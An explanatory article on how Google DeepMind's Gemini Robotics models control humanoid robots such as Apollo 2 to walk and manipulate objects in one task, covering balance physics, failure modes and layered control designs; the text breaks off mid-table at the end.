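# How Gemini Robotics 2.5 combines walking and manipulation in humanoid robots

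## What Google DeepMind released and what the robots were shown doing

Gemini Robotics 2.5 is an AI model that turns camera images and instructions in everyday language into robot movements. Google DeepMind announced it on 10 November 2026. The model runs on several kinds of robot, from tabletop arms to full humanoids with arms, hands and legs. On a humanoid, it can control the whole body, so the robot can walk to an object, pick it up and carry it away as a single task.

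To empty a bin, the robot has to walk to it, bend down, grasp the bag, lift it out without falling over, and carry it away. Sweeping may be harder, since the feet and hands have to work at the same time. Roboticists use the word loco-manipulation for moving through a space and handling objects within one task. Some robots could walk and others could handle objects well before 2026, so the interesting claim is about the combination. Google DeepMind says on the new model's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, that the model keeps adjusting the robot's centre of gravity so the robot can step, squat and bend its way through a cluttered room instead of reaching for everything from a fixed stance. In its overview of the model family, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the company adds that its robots can coordinate with people and with other robots.

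Most of this predated November. Google DeepMind first used a model to make a humanoid walk and handle objects in a single task in July 2026, with Gemini Robotics 2. The clearest example of the combined skill comes from that earlier version.

### The basic terms

Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The output is a series of numbers that mean something like "move the right hand a little forward, now close the fingers". The robot carries out a short stretch of movement, the cameras take new images, and the model produces the next stretch.

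A VLA is one kind of policy, which is a learned rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Some policies do only one thing, such as keeping a two-legged robot walking at a chosen speed. A VLA is broader because it also takes an instruction as input, so the same model can do different jobs when given different instructions.

Google DeepMind pairs the VLA with an embodied reasoning (ER) model, which plans a task, tracks its progress and sends the VLA its next instruction. Google's *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*, which introduced the first such pair, compared the two models to two functions that people also need, one for understanding and deciding and the other for acting.

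A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a joint or mechanism can move. An elbow that only bends has one, and a wrist that can bend, tilt and twist has three. An embodiment is a particular robot body, with its shape, joints, sensors and hands. Swapping only the hands on a humanoid gives a new embodiment, because finger movements that suit one hand may be useless on the other. Whole-body control means choosing the movements of legs, trunk, arms and hands together.

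In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely, often to record examples for training. On video, a teleoperated robot can look exactly like one acting on its own. Google DeepMind describes the tasks its models perform as autonomous.

### Four releases in twenty months

The first Gemini Robotics model came out in March 2025 and mainly controlled robot arms. With extra training, it could fold an origami fox or play a game of cards, and it could learn some short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. Its developers also adapted it to a humanoid. Version 1.5 followed on 25 September 2025, with more emphasis on tasks that take several steps. Google DeepMind (2025) gave the example of a request to sort objects into compost, recycling and trash according to local rules, which required looking up the rules online first.

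Neither version controlled a humanoid's legs. Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind presented the next version on 30 July 2026. She wrote that the earlier models had controlled the upper body for tabletop tasks, and that a Gemini Robotics model could now control an entire humanoid for the first time. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) is the main public record of the change. The release also brought finer control of fingers, a way for several robots to share a job, and a smaller VLA, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which runs on the robot's own computer and needs no network connection.

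Version 2.5 arrived a little over three months later. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) called it the company's most capable VLA and named three areas of improvement: dexterity, reliability and safety. The release seems to improve an existing ability, and the product pages support that reading. The overview of the 2.5 family describes bending and reaching with the whole body, screwing in a light bulb, tying knots, and two robots dividing the labour of one task. Google DeepMind's overview of the previous family, *Gemini Robotics 2*, describes all of these in almost the same words. The claims therefore date from the summer, though readers who first see them under the 2.5 name could easily think they are new.

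Google DeepMind has released its planning models far more widely than the models that move the robot. In March 2025 the first ER model went to trusted testers and partners. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes its successor, ER 1.5, as the first Gemini Robotics model made broadly available. The 1.5 VLA went only to select partners. The company kept this split in July 2026. Developers can use ER 2 through Google AI Studio, and businesses can get it in a private preview on Google's enterprise platform for AI agents, but the full and on-device VLAs are for early-access partners. People who want to test the current models can join a waitlist.

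Outside developers can test how well ER 2 plans a task or judges whether a step is finished, but they cannot run the VLA on a humanoid and count how often it falls over or drops things. For now, nearly everything the public knows about humanoids using Gemini Robotics to walk and handle objects in one task comes from Google DeepMind and its partners.

### Apollo 2

The humanoid in the July demonstrations was Apollo 2, which the Texas company Apptronik presented at the start of July 2026 together with Robot Park, a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin. According to *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* (Abdullahi, 2026), the robot and the site are meant to collect real-world data for training humanoids with Google DeepMind.

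The robot is about as tall as an adult. The humanoid.guide directory entry *Welcome, Apollo 2!* lists it at 173 centimetres and 75 kilograms, with a top speed of 5 kilometres per hour (a normal walking pace) and a rated load of 25 kilograms. A full load is a third of the robot's own weight, which is a lot for a two-legged machine to hold out in front of itself.

Apollo 2 comes with either legs or a wheeled base. In *Apollo 2*, Apptronik recommends legs for moving through spaces built for people, and wheels where stability and a high volume of work matter more. The wheeled version can also travel and handle objects, but it never has to balance on one foot. Because both versions share a name, a report that mentions "Apollo 2" doesn't necessarily describe a robot that walked.

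In July, Google DeepMind fitted Apollo 2 with the SharpaWave, a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, and it also used the Inspire hand. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a single checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained model) controlled Apollo 2 with either type of hand. The same checkpoint also controlled the Franka Duo, a two-armed robot with simple grippers and no legs.

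The directory lists 35 degrees of freedom for Apollo 2, including 12 in the hands. If the 12 covers both hands, the rest of the body has 23. Two SharpaWave hands have 44 in total, so a robot fitted with them would have 67, about two thirds of them in the hands. The legs account for a small share, but a mistake in controlling them can make the robot fall.

### The watering can

Parada's main example of whole-body control in July began with an instruction to Apollo 2 to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The instruction specifies the object and its destination, but not that the can is on a table some distance away, that the robot will have to walk there, or where it should stand when it arrives.

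The robot walked to the table and picked up the can. Still holding it, the robot took a few steps to the shelves and placed it in the green bin. Each stage of this simple chore constrains the next. The robot has to stop walking at a spot where its hand can reach the can, then walk with the added weight without dropping it. A robot that can only stand upright and extend its arms also can't reach a bottom shelf. An earlier Gemini Robotics model, which controlled only the upper body, could have grasped the can at the table but couldn't have completed the stages before or after.

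Parada describes one successful run but doesn't say how many times the robot tried, so her example shows that the robot can do this, but not how often it succeeds. She also concedes that the robots need to get faster. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* cited Google DeepMind's own figures as evidence that the robots were still slow, and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

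By Parada's account, the robot walked, grasped an object, walked again and placed it, so walking and handling mostly alternated. The two overlapped only during carrying, when the hand had to keep its grip while the legs moved. This still counts as loco-manipulation, but it is less demanding than sweeping, in which the hands push a tool against the floor while the feet change position.

### Bins, brooms and the other demonstrations

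The green bin in the watering-can task was a storage container that the robot put something into, which is different from emptying a rubbish bin. The nearest match to that job in the July material is a video of version 2, described in Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, that shows humanoids cleaning up trash and a robot tying up a garbage bag. A robot can tie a bag with its fingers while standing still. Picking up trash around a room also requires its legs, which fits Parada's statement that version 2 lets a humanoid walk, crouch, stretch and handle objects to clear a cluttered room.

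Google DeepMind's two product pages for 2.5 describe general abilities, such as stepping, squatting and bending, but don't mention emptying a bin or sweeping. The 2.5 result with the most detail about the robot and the job comes from a factory. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), the model controlled the hands and arms of an Apollo 2 in a trial with Mercedes-Benz, where the company reported a 96% success rate for picking and packing. The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the tester's definition of a completed task. The report doesn't credit the model with controlling the legs, so the trial is evidence about manipulation and adds little to the case that the model combines manipulation with walking.

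| What the robot did | Version | Robot | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried a watering can from a table to a bin on a bottom shelf | 2 | Apollo 2, walking | Parada |
| Tied knots and sealed a ziplock bag | 2 | Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Parada |
| Packed objects tightly | 2 | Franka Duo with two-fingered grippers | Parada |
| Cleaned up trash | 2 | Humanoid | Engadget |
| Picked and packed items in a factory trial | 2.5 | Apollo 2, hands and arms | EconoTimes |

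The claim about coordination also dates from July. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says robots should work in teams because no single body suits every job. A wheeled machine may do better indoors, while a humanoid copes better with uneven ground. One robot would do the part that suits its body, then hand the work over to the other. Robots also coordinate with people. A user can redirect the robot in ordinary words while it is working, and for safety, ER 2 can detect that somebody has come too close and stop the robot. Even stopping takes some control on a two-legged robot, because a humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall.

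## Why robots that can walk and can grasp fail when a task needs both

Walking and grasping constrain each other, as the watering-can task showed, so a robot can pass separate tests of walking and grasping and still fail to empty a bin. Some of the reasons are mechanical and apply to any two-legged robot. Others come from how robots learn and also affect robots on wheels.

### Balancing with something in the hands

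A robot's centre of mass is the average position of all its mass. Its support polygon is the area on the floor enclosed by its points of contact. With both feet down, the polygon covers the two footprints and the floor between them, but it shrinks to a single footprint when one foot lifts. According to *Study of Human Push Recovery* (2018), a body that is standing still stays up as long as its centre of mass is above the support polygon.

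A moving robot needs another test, because speeding up or slowing down can also tip it over. Engineers use the zero-moment point (ZMP), the point on the floor where the forces under the feet have no net tendency to tip the robot. *Dynamic Walking* (2020), a review of research on two-legged robots, gives the usual criterion that a movement is stable if the ZMP stays within the support polygon. If the point reaches the edge of the foot, the foot can start to roll over that edge.

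For a robot that keeps its centre of mass at a constant height and doesn't rotate its body, the position of the ZMP in the walking direction is

x_ZMP = x_CoM − (z_CoM / g) · a

Here x_CoM is the forward position of the centre of mass, z_CoM is its height above the floor, a is its forward acceleration, and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s². When the robot stands still, a is zero and the ZMP lies directly below the centre of mass. The review compares the robot to a cart rolling on a table with a small base. If the cart accelerates too sharply to the right, the table tips to the left.

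Suppose a 73 kg humanoid, about the weight of Apollo 2, lifts a 5 kg bag out of a bin and holds it 0.5 m ahead of its centre of mass. The combined centre of mass moves forward by (5 × 0.5) / (73 + 5) = 0.032 m, or about 3 cm. The robot can compensate by leaning back slightly. Starting to walk has a larger effect. If the centre of mass is 0.9 m high and accelerates forward at 1 m/s², the zero-moment point (ZMP) moves back by (0.9 / 9.81) × 1 = 0.092 m, or about 9 cm. Braking at the same rate moves it 9 cm forward.

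Stopping with the bag is therefore harder than setting off with it. The bag has already moved the centre of mass 3 cm forward, and braking adds 9 cm in the same direction, so the ZMP is about 12 cm ahead of its position when the robot stands still with empty hands. At Apollo 2's rated load of 25 kg, held at the same distance, the load alone would move the ZMP about 13 cm forward. The robot can hold the bag closer, brake more gently or put a foot further forward, but then its arm and leg movements have to depend on each other.

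A bag in one hand also tips the robot sideways, and a robot standing on one foot has less room to lean that way because feet are narrower than they are long. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a test in which a humanoid held 4 kg in its right hand, more than any load used in training. With a controller that received no estimate of outside forces, the load pulled the robot to the right and left its upper body visibly unbalanced.

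Bins usually stand on the floor, so the robot also has to bend. Yeom, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Free Compliant Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Dynamic Online Posture*, tested the effect of posture on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid common in research labs. The robot had to follow a walking command while keeping both hands at target positions. It succeeded in 15.6% of 90 runs with a fixed standing posture, and in 82.2% when a simple formula chose how far to crouch and lean. Crouching also helps slightly with balance, since a lower centre of mass reduces the effect of acceleration on the ZMP, but leaning over a bin moves the centre of mass forward again.

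Engineers already know about these problems. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025), a survey of the field, describes earlier work that added a payload or an outside force to simplified models of a walking robot. A bag of rubbish is harder to account for because the robot doesn't know its weight before lifting it. Correcting once at the moment of lifting isn't enough because, as *HULK* (2026) points out, the effect of a heavy load changes continuously with the position of the arms and of the object.

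### Stopping in the right place

If a robot walks up to a broom and stops with its body turned 3 degrees too far, a hand 0.6 m away will be off by 0.6 × sin 3° = 0.031 m, or about 3 cm. Many broom handles are thinner than that, so the fingers could miss the handle. This calculation assumes that both feet are in exactly the right place.

Many walking controllers take a target speed as their command. Speed can vary smoothly, but a robot can only move its feet in separate steps. *Mind Your Steps* (Montenegro, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mismatch makes robots less accurate at reaching a target and interferes with the manipulation that follows. A humanoid also drifts when it is supposed to be standing still. *PGX* (Lu, Ma and Havoutis, 2026) puts this drift at 3 to 4 cm on a simulated G1, about as much as the heading error in the example.

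A robot can correct such errors if it keeps comparing its position with what its cameras show. In *HuMI* (2026), a humanoid started 1 to 2 m from a desk, facing up to 45 degrees to either side, and had to walk over and clear paper scraps with a lint roller. It succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts. Without visual feedback to correct accumulated drift, it veered off course, lost its balance and failed all 10 attempts.

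Walking also makes the camera images worse because every footfall jolts the body. If a jolt tilts a head camera by 1 degree, an object 2 m away appears to move by about 3.5 cm. The hands and any wrist cameras shake too. *Hold My Beer* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that the G1's standard controller produces average hand accelerations of around 5 m/s² when the robot only steps in place, more than ten times the human level.

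Li and colleagues trace the shaking to a conflict between the two jobs, because walking keeps the body moving when it should move as little as possible to hold the hand steady. The arms can make small corrections continuously, but the legs can change the robot's motion only through separate contacts with the ground. When the researchers trained one policy to do both jobs on a real G1, the robot took sluggish, hesitant steps. They thought the upper body probably had too much influence on the legs.

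In *SEEC* (Jang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a walking humanoid carried a plate of snacks in each hand. The arm that compensated for the body's movement kept its snacks on the plate, while the other arm, which used a standard method for reaching a target position, dropped its snacks. A robot carrying an open bin across a room faces much the same problem.

The robot may also be unable to see what it needs to. A bag held in front of the body may hide the floor and the robot's feet, and the robot can see the bottom of a bin only from above. *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026) reports related failures on a four-legged robot with an arm, which had to walk to a cube and pick it up. When the cube left the useful part of the camera view, the policy didn't reliably turn the body to find it again. At other times the robot didn't walk far enough, and the arm started moving with the cube at the edge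 of its reach. In both cases, the body was poorly positioned before the gripper had done anything. The tests were too informal to give a failure rate.

### Forces that push back

A broom pushes on the robot's hands with a force that depends on how the robot sweeps. Suppose the bristles catch during a forward stroke, and the broom pushes back with 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a 3 kg object, at a height of 1 m. For a 73 kg robot standing still, this moves the zero-moment point (ZMP) back by (30 × 1) / (73 × 9.81) = 0.042 m, or about 4 cm. A backward stroke with the same resistance moves it 4 cm forward. If the robot steps while it sweeps, some of these pushes will come when only one foot is on the floor.

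Emptying a bin produces less regular forces. When the robot tips the bin, rubbish slides towards the rim and then falls out, so a robot that had leaned back to balance 5 kg is now leaning back with an empty bin. A bag that snags on the rim has a similar effect, because its resistance grows as the robot pulls and vanishes when the bag comes free.

The low-level controller is mostly responsible for reacting to all this. It is the fast program that turns movement targets into joint commands and keeps the robot upright, and it often can't measure the forces at the hands. The G1 that Yeom and colleagues used has no force sensors in its wrists, so their software estimated the forces from motor torques. A controller without such an estimate has to rely on signs such as the body's tilt and the joint angles.

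Training with free arms makes those signs misleading. During that training, an unexpected tilt comes from the robot's own movement or a bump to its body, so the controller learns to respond to those. A steady pull on the hands can cause a similar tilt, but the robot has to lean against the pull for as long as it lasts. Controllers can learn to do this by training with forces on the hands. The humanoids in *FALCON* (2025) trained this way and leaned against strong forward and backward forces in tasks that included pulling a cart.

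Yeom and colleagues compared three controllers on a real G1. The first had trained without target positions for the hands or forces on them, the second with varied hand targets but no forces, and the third with both. They then pulled and pushed the robot, ten times for each kind of disturbance. A trial failed if the robot lost its balance, took a step it couldn't recover from, or needed the overhead safety frame.

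| Disturbance | No hand targets or forces in training | Hand targets only | Hand targets and forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull on the torso, 40–60 N | 8/10 | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Push on the torso | 7/10 | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| Forward pull on the hands, 20–40 N | 1/10 | 5/10 | 10/10 |
| Push on the hands | 0/10 | 3/10 | 9/10 |
| Sideways pull on the hands, 40–60 N | 0/10 | 2/10 | 8/10 |

All three controllers handled forces on the torso well, and with ten attempts each, the differences between them are too small to mean much. With forces on the hands, the controller that had trained without hand targets or forces almost always failed, even though the forward pulls on the hands were weaker than the pulls on the torso. The researchers applied the pushes by hand without measuring them, so the results for pulls are more reliable. A robot with this weakness could still score well on a balance test that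 only pushes its chest.

Their simulations also tested steady and sudden forces separately. Under a steady load on one hand, the controller trained only with hand targets succeeded in 70.0% of runs, and the one also trained with forces succeeded in 72.2%. Under sudden pushes on the hands, the rates were 40.0% and 63.3%, respectively. Training with hand targets alone may therefore be nearly enough for carrying a full bag, but not for sweeping or pulling a snagged bag free.

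A robot's accuracy with empty hands is also a poor guide to how well it handles a load. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) compares two policies that differed only in whether random forces acted on the hands during training. In simulation without disturbances, they followed movements about equally well. Under load, the policy trained without hand forces let the arm move much further from its commanded position.

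To clean a floor, a robot has to press the broom against it while staying upright. *Learning Force-Reactive Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) studied the same problem with a humanoid wiping a whiteboard. Images alone don't show whether the eraser is pressing on the board or hovering just above it. The researchers moved the board 3 cm nearer or further away, so that repeating the demonstrated movement produced either no contact or too much force. A policy without force information erased the strip in 3 of 10 attempts and usually hovered above the board, while the force-aware policy succeeded in 8. A heading error of 3 degrees can also displace a hand by 3 cm, so a small mistake in walking could keep the broom from touching the floor.

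Uneven pressure also causes problems. In *FWBC-VLA* (2026), comparison models did not keep even contact with a whiteboard while wiping it, and ink was still visible after five minutes. *ω-0* (2026) tests a humanoid on a task similar to sweeping, mopping black water stains off a floor. The robot gets one point for grasping and controlling the mop, one for effective contact with the stained area, and one for removing every stain, so it can earn the first point and still leave the floor dirty.

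### Skills learned separately

*OpenHLM* (2026) observes that most humanoid systems use separate controllers for the upper and lower body. The legs then serve as little more than a mobile base for the arms. This makes training easier, but the arms learn from a limited set of foot positions and body orientations. After walking, the robot may be standing in a way that none of the training examples covered.

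*N2M* (Chai, Lee and Lim, 2025) tested how well a simulated mobile robot could close a drawer from different positions. Two policies trained on demonstrations from one fixed position succeeded in 93% and 97% of attempts from that position, but in only 16% and 15% from other positions where the arm could still reach the drawer. Each figure is an average over six sets of 50 attempts. The robot didn't have to balance on two legs, so balance can't explain the loss. From a new position, the policy receives an unfamiliar image of the drawer, and the arm has to approach it along a different path.

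Lu and colleagues ran a similar test in November 2026 with a simulated G1 humanoid, which had to lift a box from a shelf and carry it to a container. They further trained two VLAs, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, on the same 100 demonstrations, all of which began from one starting pose. They then shifted the start at random by up to 30 cm in each direction and turned the robot by up to 30 degrees. The models controlled the walking as well as the arms, so they could in principle have steered the robot back to a familiar position.

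| Model | Starting pose | Lifted the box | Delivered the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | As in the demonstrations | 95% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.6 | Shifted and turned | 25% | 20% |
| π0.5 | As in the demonstrations | 95% | 10% |
| π0.5 | Shifted and turned | 60% | 5% |

Each percentage comes from at least 20 attempts, so a gap of 5 points could be a single attempt, but the fall from 95% to 25% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Many of the shifts were much larger than the few centimetres by which a robot might miss its mark after a careful approach, so the loss in ordinary use would probably be smaller, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

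These results explain why multiplying separate success rates gives the wrong answer. Suppose a robot reaches the bin in 95% of attempts, and its grasping policy also succeeds in 95% of attempts from the stance used in training. Multiplying the two gives about 90%. The correct calculation is

P(reaches the bin and grasps the bag) = P(reaches the bin) × P(grasps the bag, given the stance in which it arrived)

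If the grasp works only 25% of the time from the stances that walking produces, the combined success rate is about 24%. The 95% measured in the grasping test was accurate, but the robot was standing in a different position in that test.

In the box task, the robot also failed after grasping the box, even from the familiar start. Both models lifted the box in 95% of attempts, but GR00T delivered it in only 55% and π0.5 in 10%, because the robot lost the box on the way. *EgoAlign* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a real G1 moving an object between varying positions. The robot picked up the object in 90% of attempts but completed the task in 40%, because turning errors while carrying the object took the robot out of the test area or kept it from reaching the table. In *WholeBodyVLA* (2025), a comparison system made of separate modules grasped bags in 22 of 25 attempts but completed the sideways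 move and squat that followed in only 12.

Robots sometimes fail while switching between grasping and walking. The policy in *VioLA* (2026) completed 31 of 35 attempts at tasks such as closing a laptop and turning a chair. But when a humanoid had to carry a bottle, every version of the policy failed all five of its attempts, and some of those failures happened during the change from grasping to walking.

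Errors that don't cause an immediate failure can build up. In *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026), a humanoid moved boxes between stacks. If it grasped a box slightly off centre, it set the box down slightly out of place, and the error grew over several moves. Uncertainty about the robot's position after it walked with a box left even less room for error. A robot that empties several bins in a row could have the same problem each time it puts one back.

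A policy also has to identify which part of the job it is doing. A robot holding a bag over a bin might be taking out the old bag or putting in a new one, and the two situations can look almost the same. *FetchMan* (2026) found that the policy's inputs didn't show when its scripted demonstrations switched between walking, reaching and handling, which made the demonstrations hard to imitate. In a coffee-fetching task, Lu and colleagues saw π0.5 carry a mug past the coffee machine and deliver it without brewing anything. They also note that walking and near-stillness take up most of a long demonstration, so a model that imitates the whole recording may learn to stand still when it should act.

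GR00T already had much of the ability it seemed to lack. When Lu and colleagues had a conventional program handle the walking, the order of the stages and the retries, GR00T's success rate on the coffee task rose from 35% to 80% without further training, and from 20% to 80% when the robot started from shifted poses. The program changed several things at once, so the gain can't be attributed to better positioning alone.

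Better imitation of body movements doesn't solve the problem by itself. In one comparison in *GRAIL* (2026), the version that followed the intended body movements most accurately had the lowest success rate at handling objects. Training the arms and legs together also has a drawback. The arms adapt to one particular way of walking, so even an improvement to the legs could mean training the arms again. Jang and colleagues tested this in simulation by pairing arm policies with a walking controller they hadn't trained with. An arm policy trained on top of a finished walking controller failed in every test because the arms moved too violently. One that had learned alongside its walking controller kept working, but the average acceleration of the hand rose by 57%.

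## Ways to control legs, arms and hands together

A humanoid needs new commands for dozens of joints many times a second. Published systems differ in how many programs produce those commands and in what one program passes to the next. These choices affect how well the arms and legs work together and how easily engineers can change the control of either.

### Walk, stop, then manipulate

In the simplest design, the robot walks and manipulates objects at separate times. A navigation program uses camera images or a map to send walking speeds to a leg controller. When the robot reaches its destination, it stops, and a manipulation policy turns new camera images into arm and finger movements. A third program, often a fixed list of stages and conditions, switches between navigation and manipulation. The leg controller runs throughout because the robot also has to balance while it reaches.

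Engineers can build and test each part separately, and the approach can work well, as it did in Lu and colleagues' coffee task. However, the humanoid maker Figure describes the switches between walking and grasping as slow and brittle in *Introducing Helix 02*, published in January 2026.

*WholeBodyVLA* tests how much performance a robot loses by switching between separate systems for walking and manipulation. In one version, a person wearing a headset stood in for a very good navigation program, steering an AgiBot X2 humanoid with a joystick and then handing over to the learned policy for the manipulation. In the full system, one VLA commanded both the walking and the arms. Each version had 25 attempts at each of three tasks, and the judges didn't know which version they were watching.

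The full system completed 13 attempts at putting a paper bag into a carton and the alternating version completed 12. Both completed 22 attempts at pushing a 50 kg cart. They differed mainly on a task in which the robot squatted to grasp a box, stood up, turned and put the box on a cart. The full system completed this task 17 times and the alternating version 9 times, with most of the additional failures occurring at the grasp. The person steering had never seen the training demonstrations, so they may have stopped the robot in positions that weren't in the policy's training data. Alternation therefore seems to lower success greatly when a task requires a precise stance, but only slightly otherwise.

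A robot that strictly alternates between walking and using its arms also can't step while it sweeps. Scripted actions can overlap, though. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes software that lets an engineer arrange walking and arm actions in a tree and set which ones run at the same time. With it, a humanoid called Alex walked through doors and sorted balls between two tables. The engineer has to work out which actions should overlap for each new job.

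### Solving for the whole body at each instant

Model-based whole-body control calculates commands for all the joints together, instead of moving the legs and arms in turn. The inputs are the robot's measured joint positions and speeds, which feet are on the floor, and target motions for parts such as the hands and trunk. The output is usually a torque for each motor. *Optimization-Based Control for Dynamic Legged Robots* (2022), a review of the field, reports that controllers repeat this calculation every 1 to 10 milliseconds.

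Each calculation chooses the accelerations a, the motor torques τ and the floor forces f that make this sum as small as possible:

w₁‖a_CoM − a\*_CoM‖² + w₂‖a_hand − a\*_hand‖² + w₃‖τ‖²

The starred terms are the target accelerations of the centre of mass and the hand. The last term penalizes large torques, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each goal counts. This formula simplifies the review's example and adds a term for the hand. The solution must also satisfy several constraints.

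| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M·a + h = Sᵀτ + Jᵀf | The motion obeys the laws of physics |
| J·a + J̇·v = 0 | Feet on the floor stay where they are |
| f_up ≥ 0 and \|f_sideways\| ≤ μ·f_up | Feet can't pull on the floor or slip |
| \|τ\| ≤ τ_max | No motor exceeds its limit |

M describes how the robot's mass resists acceleration, h combines the effects of gravity and current movement, and S selects the joints that have motors. J relates joint movement to foot movement, J̇ is the rate of change of J, v is the current velocity, and μ is the friction coefficient.

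The physics constraint links the movements of the arms and legs because no motor connects the trunk to the room, so the robot can move its centre of mass only by pushing on the floor. If lifting a bag quickly would require a foot to pull upwards on the floor, the solver must find a slower lift or a different posture.

Goals often conflict, and their weights then determine the compromise. Suppose a bag is slightly out of reach, so the hand can advance only if the trunk does. The hand goal requires a forward acceleration of 1 m/s², and the balance goal requires zero. If the balance goal has ten times the weight of the hand goal, the best compromise is 1/(10 + 1) ≈ 0.09 m/s², so the hand barely moves. With equal weights, it is 0.5 m/s². According to the review, choosing weights becomes difficult as the number of goals grows. Engineers can also rank the goals strictly, so that a lower-ranked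 goal never interferes with a higher-ranked one.

This method lets engineers change the priorities without retraining anything, as *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out. But the controller's output is only as good as its model of the robot and its load. If the model omits a 5 kg bag held 0.5 m in front of the body, the equations leave out a tipping torque of 5 × 9.81 × 0.5 ≈ 25 newton-metres. *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025) lists payloads, friction, contact forces and sensor noise among the factors that disrupt such controllers outside controlled settings.

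Solving for one instant also doesn't account for what happens next, so the robot may reach so far that, a moment later, no allowed movement can keep it upright. Model predictive control (MPC) reduces this problem by repeatedly planning the next short stretch of movement.

Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute put a learned policy on top of such a system for the humanoid Atlas. The policy takes camera images, the state of the body and a written instruction. It outputs positions and orientations for the hands, feet and trunk, along with neck and gripper movements. Operators use the same interface to teleoperate the robot through its MPC system. Each prediction covers 1.6 seconds of movement at 30 commands a second, and the robot usually carries out the first 0.8 seconds before the policy predicts again. In an uncut video, Atlas steps, squats, pulls out a bin on a bottom shelf and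 fills it with robot parts. Boston Dynamics gives no success rates.

### A slow VLA above a fast balance controller

Many recent systems use a learned controller in place of the optimisation. Engineers train it in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many movements and the ones that score well become more likely. Such a controller doesn't have to solve equations of motion while the robot moves, but its behaviour is harder to predict. *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control* (2026) gives this unpredictability as a reason some researchers combine the two methods. For example, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) combined reinforcement learning with trajectory optimisation, which calculates a whole movement in advance, in *AMO*. Their G1 could pick up and place objects at widely different heights.

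The VLA above the controller runs more slowly because it is much larger. A simplified walking model shows why the robot can't wait for it. If the centre of mass stays at height z and the floor's push acts at a fixed point, a small horizontal offset c₀ from that point grows as

c(t) = c₀ · cosh(t · √(g/z))

With z = 0.9 m, an offset of 2 cm grows to 2.1 cm after 0.1 seconds and 14 cm after 0.8 seconds. A robot that followed 0.8 seconds of planned movement without correcting its balance could easily fall. A 0.1-second delay is less dangerous when the robot is leaning slowly, but it must respond faster to footfalls and sudden pulls.

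*WholeBodyVLA* is a good example of the layered design. Its VLA produces about ten outputs a second on a separate workstation, and its leg controller runs 50 times a second on a small computer in the robot. With a planning model added above the VLA, the instruction "empty the bin" could pass through the system as follows:

1. The planning model turns the instruction into a first step, such as "walk to the bin and take out the bag".
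2. The VLA receives this text and an image from the head camera. It outputs joint angles for the arms and four numbers for the legs. Three of these are flags for moving forwards or backwards, moving sideways, and turning. Each flag is −1, 0 or 1. The fourth number is the standing height. While the bin is 2 m straight ahead, the flags are 1, 0 and 0.
3. The leg controller runs about five times for each VLA output. It gets no images. Its inputs are the four numbers, the trunk's rotation, the direction of gravity, the joint positions and speeds, and its own previous output. It smooths the change from 0 to 1 so that the robot doesn't lurch, then sets targets for the leg joints. The motors follow these targets.
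4. Near the bin, the VLA sets the forward flag to 0 and lowers the standing height. At 0.3 m/s, the robot covers 3 cm between one VLA output and the next, so even a stop that comes one output late can put the hand in the wrong place.
5. The arms reach into the bin and the gripper closes on the bag. As the arms take the weight, the body starts to tilt. The leg controller corrects the tilt, although nothing in its input says that the robot is holding a bag.
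6. The VLA raises the standing height, sets the turning flag and then the forward flag. Its arm commands keep the bag in front of the body while the robot walks.

The researchers examined 50 failed attempts for each of four movements: advancing, sidestepping, turning and squatting. For every movement except squatting, most failures came from walking errors, such as stopping early, overshooting or facing the wrong way, that left the object or the basket out of reach. Stumbles and serious collisions were much less common.

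In simulation, the leg controller left the robot an average of 21 cm from the intended spot after a command to walk for five seconds at 0.3 m/s, which should cover 1.5 m. A controller without cameras can't detect that error, so the VLA has to correct it using camera images.

### What passes between the layers

A VLA may produce a sensible plan that the layer below cannot take as input. The table shows what some systems pass to that layer.

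| Interface | What the upper model sends | What it can't specify |
|---|---|---|
| *WholeBodyVLA* | Arm joint angles, three direction flags, standing height | Walking speed or the position of one foot |
| Decoupled control, as tested in *OpenHLM* | Arm targets, walking velocity, body height | The position of one foot |
| Atlas | Positions and orientations of hands, feet and trunk | The angle of each knee or elbow |
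| Whole-body control in *OpenHLM* | 32 numbers for the body's joints, plus two grippers | How hard to push |

*OpenHLM* compares three interfaces on a real G1. The first, decoupled control, used one controller for the legs and a separate calculation for the arms. The second let the upper model control the head and both wrists and issue a walking command, while a motion planner planned the leg movements. The third let the upper model control every joint. The researchers recorded 40 demonstrations of each task with each interface and trained one VLA per interface. They scored how much of each task the robot completed, averaged over five attempts.

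| Task | Decoupled | Head and wrists | All joints |
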